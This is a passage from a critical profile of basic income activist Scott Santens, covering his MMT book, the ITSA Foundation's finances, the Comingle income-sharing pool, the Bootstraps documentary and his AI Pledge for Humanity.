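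Yang endorsed Broihier in May and, according to Public News Service's *Asparagus Farmer Running for Senate Gets Yang Endorsement* (2020), called his candidacy a continuation of the movement Yang had begun. A week before the vote, Louisville Public Media (2020) counted Broihier among the three main candidates but described his fight as uphill. Amy McGrath, who objected to sending $1,000 a month "even to a millionaire like Sen. McConnell", narrowly beat the state representative Charles Booker, and Broihier finished a distant third. Booker had also supported a basic income, in an op-ed published a month before Santens joined Broihier's team.

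In August 2020 Santens spoke at the convention of the Movement for a People's Party, which wanted an alternative to the Democrats. He then announced that he would vote for Joe Biden, partly because he hoped for monthly stimulus cheques, and in 2021 he promoted Yang's new Forward Party.

### *Let There Be Money*

The platinum coins reflected a larger change in his thinking. Santens had long treated modern monetary theory (MMT) as just another way to look at public spending. Then he watched Congress send out about $1 trillion in cash within a year, and he read *The Deficit Myth* by the economist Stephanie Kelton. He spent seven months working on *Why We Need Modern Monetary Theory (MMT)*, an essay of nearly 14,000 words, which he published on Vocal. In *My New (And First) Book*, he admitted that fewer than 2,000 people had read the essay to the end. He therefore self-published it as a short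 book, *Let There Be Money* (2021).

According to MMT, a government that issues its own currency creates money when it spends and destroys money when it taxes, so it doesn't have to collect money before spending it, although most people assume it does. In this view, the government can't run out of dollars, but prices rise if spending outruns what the country's workers, materials and factories can produce. Santens compares the economy to a bathtub, with spending as the tap, tax as the drain and inflation as water on the floor. He adds that the tub can grow, because businesses expand when they have more customers than they can serve.

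He thinks the 2020 stimulus cheques show why basic income needs this theory. Even in an emergency, Congress limited them to people below certain incomes, using old tax returns that no longer showed who was in need. He blames this on worry about the cost. He argues that if politicians stopped thinking of tax as the source of the money, they could pay everyone first and tax the money back from people who didn't need it.

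Santens directs his case that MMT needs a basic income at the theory's supporters, who mostly prefer a guaranteed job for anyone who wants one. To illustrate their claim that taxes give money its value, they like to tell a story about Warren Mosler, an investor who helped develop MMT. Mosler offered his children business cards for doing chores, but they ignored the offer until he demanded a number of cards each month and threatened to take away their video games. Santens points out that Mosler never threatened to stop feeding them. The children worked for luxuries with their basic needs already met, as everyone could under a basic income. He argues that with only a job guarantee, people would have to accept pointless work or live in poverty.

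Santens replies to concerns about inflation that price rises would depend on what people buy and whether businesses can supply it, and that most people would come out ahead anyway. He gives the example of someone with $20,000 a year who receives another $24,000 in newly created money while prices rise by 5%. He calculates that the $44,000 would buy what $41,800 did before, leaving that person more than twice as well off, while someone with $500,000 a year would lose slightly.

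By the same arithmetic, everyone with an income below $456,000 gains. This is a problem because if nearly all Americans can buy more, somebody has to produce the extra goods. Paying every adult $24,000 would cost about $6 trillion, which Santens puts at 27% of GDP. The 5% is an assumption that holds only if the economy has an enormous amount of slack. As evidence that it might, he offers a rough calculation based on the Second World War and a measure of industrial capacity in use, which stood at 76% in 2021. Within a year of the essay, US inflation passed 9%. Economists still argue over how much of that came from the stimulus and how much from disrupted supply chains.

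Widerquist (2024), in *Functional Finance and the Sustainability of Universal Basic Income*, accepts much of the theory but calculates that a livable basic income without new taxes would put between $2 trillion and $6 trillion a year into a $20 trillion economy, far more than it could absorb outside a deep recession. Taxes would have to remove most of that money. Santens also wants taxes on carbon, land and transactions to do this, so his position is closer to Widerquist's than the title of his book suggests. But if the taxes have to be about as large as before, MMT changes how Santens explains the funding of a basic income without doing much to reduce its cost.

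Another difficulty is that under MMT, Congress would have to raise taxes or cut spending whenever prices rose too fast. Santens asks whether it can be trusted to do that and answers "probably not". He suggests payments that switch on and off automatically with economic conditions, and electoral reforms to produce a better Congress. But basic income would then have to wait for a campaign for electoral reform, which would be at least as hard as the campaign for basic income itself.

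He ended the essay by saying he was now much less interested in presenting basic income as something with "pay-fors". In 2026 he published an article called *How Do We Pay for Universal Basic Income?*

### What others say of him

The historian Rutger Bregman, who wrote a popular book in favour of basic income, calls Santens "by far, the most effective basic income activist out there". The quotation appears in Santens's publicity, and it is unclear what comparison Bregman was making. Much of the other praise is exchanged among a few allies. Yang and Santens both endorsed Gisèle Huff's memoir, Santens sits on the board of her fund, and she and Santens both advised the organisation Yang founded.

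People outside that circle say less. LEO Weekly described him only as "a vociferous Yang supporter" whom Broihier had hired. Widerquist names Santens, Geoff Crocker and the anthropologist David Graeber among the writers who have used MMT to support a basic income. That is real recognition from a scholar who disagrees with part of the argument, but he is also a veteran of the same movement and had vouched for Santens's crowdfunding record in 2015.

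Broihier's campaign is the clearest example of how Santens's influence works. Yang's campaign had already caught Broihier's interest, through his son, before Santens answered Broihier's questions and wrote the policy. Yang could reach millions of people who had never heard of basic income, while Santens has mostly been useful to those who then wanted to know how it would work.

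## The ITSA Foundation and the AI Pledge for Humanity, 2023 to 2026

Until 2023, Santens mostly gave his time to candidates and to organisations that other people had founded. In March of that year he founded the Income To Support All (ITSA) Foundation, whose short name is a pun on "it's a foundation". It raises money for two projects that other people created: Comingle, an online pool in which members share part of their income, and *Bootstraps*, a documentary series.

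As Santens explained in *Introducing the Income To Support All Foundation*, people had been bringing him project ideas for years, and after ChatGPT launched in late 2022 he decided to back the two with the best chance. He thought that public demand for a basic income was far too weak and that the US government would not respond even if it grew. In his view, people would be in a stronger position to force the change if they already had a basic income, but they don't. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem and proposed to get around it by starting a small basic income with private money. Critics had often told him that if he believed in the idea so much, he should just do it, and he wrote that he accepted the challenge.

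In the same essay he attacked philanthropy, arguing that charities give poor people things other than cash because they assume poor people would misspend it, and that many charities now exist mainly to employ their own staff. He made an exception for groups such as GiveDirectly, which sends people cash. ITSA is an awkward case by that standard, because it pays for software and a film. The $1.5 million it raised in 2024 could have given 500 people $250 a month for a year. Santens hopes the two projects will eventually do more good than that.

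### Money and governance

ITSA raised $53,000 in its first year. In October 2024 it announced that it had reached its $1.5 million target for that year. *Income To Support All Foundation Reaches $1.5 Million Fundraising Goal* (Santens, 2024) reports that $500,000 came as a grant. Another $500,000 was conditional on ITSA raising the same amount elsewhere, which it did through smaller grants and individual gifts. These two contributions made up two-thirds of the total, and Santens did not name the donors.

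Santens added that ITSA had secured "six figures per month in recurring donations", which is hard to believe. That would be at least $1.2 million a year, but ITSA had already announced about $1.5 million by October 2024, and its revenue for the full year was about the same. He may have meant six figures a year.

The revenue figure comes from *Income to Support All Foundation*, a summary of the charity's 2024 tax filing by the data company Lucido. The summary lists total assets of $696,000 and six unpaid officers and board members, including the president. Santens therefore seems to have taken no salary from ITSA that year, though he still had his crowdfunded income. Lucido puts expenses at $0, which must be a gap in the data. If ITSA took in about $1.55 million in its first two years and had $696,000 left, it had spent roughly $850,000.

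The Internal Revenue Service recognised ITSA as a public charity in January 2024, according to *Income To Support All Foundation*, a profile by the accounting firm Holdings. Its six unpaid posts were president, chair-secretary, vice-chair, treasurer and two ordinary board members. Amy Wilson, who had spent more than two decades building personnel software at companies including Oracle and Workday, joined the board in September 2026.

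Around the end of 2025, the ITSA Foundation won a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT. It was one of 208 recipients out of nearly 3,000 applicants. It did not disclose the amount, but said the grant would support its running costs so that all other donations could go to projects.

### How Comingle works

Conrad Shaw, a filmmaker, and Josh Worth, a graphic designer, had been developing Comingle for years before ITSA took it on. Each member pledges 7% of their income, and every week the software divides the pool equally among all members, so each receives 7% of the members' average income. For everyone to receive $50 a week, members have to take home an average of about $714 a week, or $3,095 a month.

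A payout of $50 a week comes to about $217 a month. A member who takes home $2,000 a month pays in $140 and ends up $77 ahead, while one who takes home $5,000 pays in $350 and ends up $133 behind. A member who takes home $3,095 breaks even. The arithmetic is the same as in the flat tax and basic income that Santens sketched in 2015, except that members can leave Comingle.

That makes the payout depend on who joins. Suppose ten people sign up, five taking home $2,000 a month and five taking home $5,000. The average is $3,500, and everyone receives $245 a month. If eight of the ten take home $2,000, the average falls to $2,600 and the payout to $182, or about $42 a week. If all ten take home $2,000, each gets their own $140 back.

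High earners also have a financial reason to leave. Each departure lowers the average, so some members who used to gain start to lose and have a reason to leave too. Health insurers face a similar problem when their healthiest customers drop out.

Shaw and Worth said in an early interview that they hoped helping others would be reason enough to join, as Toussaint reported in *New app is going to create a community-funded basic income*. They added that a member who gives now might receive later, after losing a job or once bigger earners have joined. Worth, a freelancer, liked the idea of paying in more during good weeks and still getting a payout in weeks without work. Shaw thought wealthy people would value a form of giving in which about 99% of the money reaches its recipients.

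The insurance argument makes sense for people with uneven incomes, but it is weak for someone who takes home a steady $8,000 a month and would give away about $343 of it. For that person, Comingle is a donation that competes with every other cause.

The model has needed quite a lot of nonprofit funding, although Shaw also told Toussaint that it did not require any. In 2023 Comingle set out to crowdfund $75,000 in a month and passed that goal a week early. Santens counted more than 600 backers in *Comingle Crowdfund Success and Other Basic Income News*, including Andrew Yang, who gave $5,000 during one of the live online conversations Santens hosted to promote the campaign. Santens planned to continue these conversations weekly, with news and a guest, and he now hosts a video programme called *The Basic Income Show*.

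ITSA's grants have since paid for much of the development. Santens writes on the donation page *ITSA UBI Project* that gifts will also partly subsidise the payout after the launch.

### From 100,000 people to 99

In 2023 Santens hoped that, with full funding, at least 100,000 Americans would be receiving about $250 a month through Comingle by the end of 2025, or about $25 million a month in total. In October 2024 he announced that both projects were fully funded and would come out in 2025. In December 2025 he became the third person with a bank account linked to Comingle.

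His later forecasts were smaller but still too optimistic. In December 2025 he hoped to admit the first 100 people by March or April 2026. That spring, when the ITSA Foundation was about to reach 20 test members, he hoped Comingle would be ready for its first 1,000 by May or June. It had 55 active members by 1 September, according to that day's *ITSA Newsletter* (Santens, 2026), and 72 a month later. On 1 December, eleven months after the original target date, it had 99, about a thousandth of the number originally planned.

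Slow software explains part of the delay, since Santens has described the early members as testers who find bugs. Comingle also has too few high earners. To protect the $50 payout, it keeps some applicants on a waiting list until people with above-average incomes join. The list more than doubled, from 30 people on 1 September to 67 on 1 December, while membership rose by 80%. In the *ITSA Newsletter* of 1 December, Santens (2026) estimated that each new member with an above-average income would make room for one to three people from the list.

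The waiting list is a sensible way to stop the payout from collapsing, but it makes the people who would gain most wait. ITSA could admit them by making up the difference. At $77 a month each, 67 people on $2,000 would cost it about $5,000 a month. Admitting 100,000 would cost $7.7 million a month, so Comingle can't get close to its original target without high earners.

In the latest week Santens reported, 26% of members gave more than they received. He said $2,170 moved from above-average to below-average earners, apparently in that week alone, or about $83 from each giver and $30 to each receiver. At that rate, the yearly total would be about $113,000, well below what ITSA has spent so far.

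Some of the $2,170 may also come from the timing of paychecks. A member who takes home $2,000 every other Friday pays in $140 that week and counts as a giver, then pays in little or nothing the next week and counts as a receiver. Unless Comingle spreads income over the pay period, its weekly figures will overstate how much money moves from richer members to poorer ones.

Santens also reports that the payments reduced poverty among members by 17.6% in November, measured by how far their incomes were below the federal poverty line. With 99 members, a change in a few people's circumstances could move that number a lot.

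Comingle has shown that several dozen strangers will share part of their income every week, which is more testing than most basic income proposals get. So far it has barely tested his chicken-and-egg theory. An extra $77 a month helps with groceries but is unlikely to free anyone to campaign. Santens also recruits members through his own newsletter, so most of them presumably supported basic income already. In 2023 he called Comingle "essentially a voluntary UBI". By September 2026 he was telling readers that it would "never be a full-on UBI" and could not replace public policy.

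### *Bootstraps*

*Bootstraps*, the other project Santens picked in 2023, also came from Shaw. Shaw crowdfunded the money to pay a group of Americans a basic income, and the documentary director Deia Schlosberg filmed them. Eleven households took part, with 21 people by Santens's count in 2023. Each adult received $1,000 a month and each child $333. The payments ran for about two and a half years, from 2018 to mid-2020.

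UBI Piloters Network's *Newsletter 29* (2026) puts the cost of the series at $2.7 million over more than eight years. Paying 21 adults for 30 months would cost $630,000, so most of the money probably went into making the film.

A film can show things that a survey misses, such as why someone left a job or what a couple argued about when the money came. If a payment changed a family's life, viewers may see how, but they can't tell what would have happened without it, because there was no comparison group. Eleven households are also too few to represent the country, and people may behave differently when they are being filmed. The last few months of payments fell during the pandemic, which Santens blames for the disappointing results of other trials.

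Santens has described *Bootstraps* as an unbiased investigation that would show the effects "for better or worse", but he also wanted the series to encourage viewers to sign up for Comingle. The team plans at least 100 free public screenings to accompany the release. The series is therefore campaign material, even if it tells the individual stories honestly.

The release has also been delayed. In 2023 Santens expected a ten-part series to appear on a streaming service. In July 2026 the team still expected a release on a major streaming network that year. Almost 200 people watched the first two episodes in Toronto in August, after BIEN's world congress. About 200 more saw them in Portland, Oregon, in September, before an American basic income conference of which ITSA was the biggest sponsor. In the *ITSA Newsletter* of 1 October, Santens (2026) then moved the wide release to 2027.

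The current plan is to release the series on YouTube from February 2027, in 14 episodes with two long breaks for local events. It will be free to watch there, though the change of plan may also mean that no streaming service wanted it.

### The AI Pledge for Humanity

By the spring of 2026 Santens had lost patience with technology leaders who say that AI will make something like a basic income necessary. In his post launching the AI Pledge for Humanity, he named Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI among them. He argued that such talk does harm when they don't back it with money, because if the people building AI don't prepare for the disruption they predict, everyone else will reasonably conclude that it can't be that bad.

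He made two main exceptions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had put $14 million of his own money into the OpenResearch trial, and Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey had given tens of millions of dollars to pilots and research. Santens did not mention in the post that OpenAI's foundation had recently given ITSA a grant, which readers might have wanted to know.

People with money to commit can join the pledge as founding signatories, promising part of their income or wealth to cash programmes, pilots or campaigns for basic income. Everyone else can join by signing an ITSA-sponsored petition to pressure those who profit from AI.

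The pledge sets no minimum. Santens suggests 1% of wealth, 5% of income or "anything you choose", and founding signatories don't have to publish an amount or a recipient. Only fourteen of about a hundred entries on the founding list at Action Network, which hosts the petition, give a percentage. The percentages range from 0.25% of income, from an emeritus professor in Dublin, to 90%, from the head of an AI governance group. Santens promises 5% of his gross income to ITSA and Comingle. He is one of several signatories who support organisations they run.

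Andrew Yang and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz appear near the top of the list with no amount or recipient listed. Moskovitz's missing amount matters because even a small fraction of 1% of his fortune would exceed everything ITSA has raised.

The pledge is also loosely worded. Signatories promise to invest "meaningfully" from any earnings related to AI, so anyone without such earnings owes nothing under that clause. The pledge includes no way to check whether anyone pays. For most signatories, the commitment is public and named but not specific, though Santens called it a "public, named, specific commitment".

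The petition had 922 signatures at the start of September 2026, and Action Network later counted 1,099. The founding list includes the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith, the author Martin Ford and the heads of a few small AI businesses, but no one who runs a leading AI company, such as Musk, Hassabis, Suleyman or Altman.

Santens accepts that private giving could never pay for a national basic income and that most of the money would have to come from taxes. He writes that people can't credibly support an AI dividend while lobbying against the means to fund one. But signers of the pledge only have to back the "political and economic will" for a dividend, so they could sign without naming a sum or supporting any particular tax. Santens wants supporters to send the link to any technology leader who praises basic income and ask, "will you sign it?"
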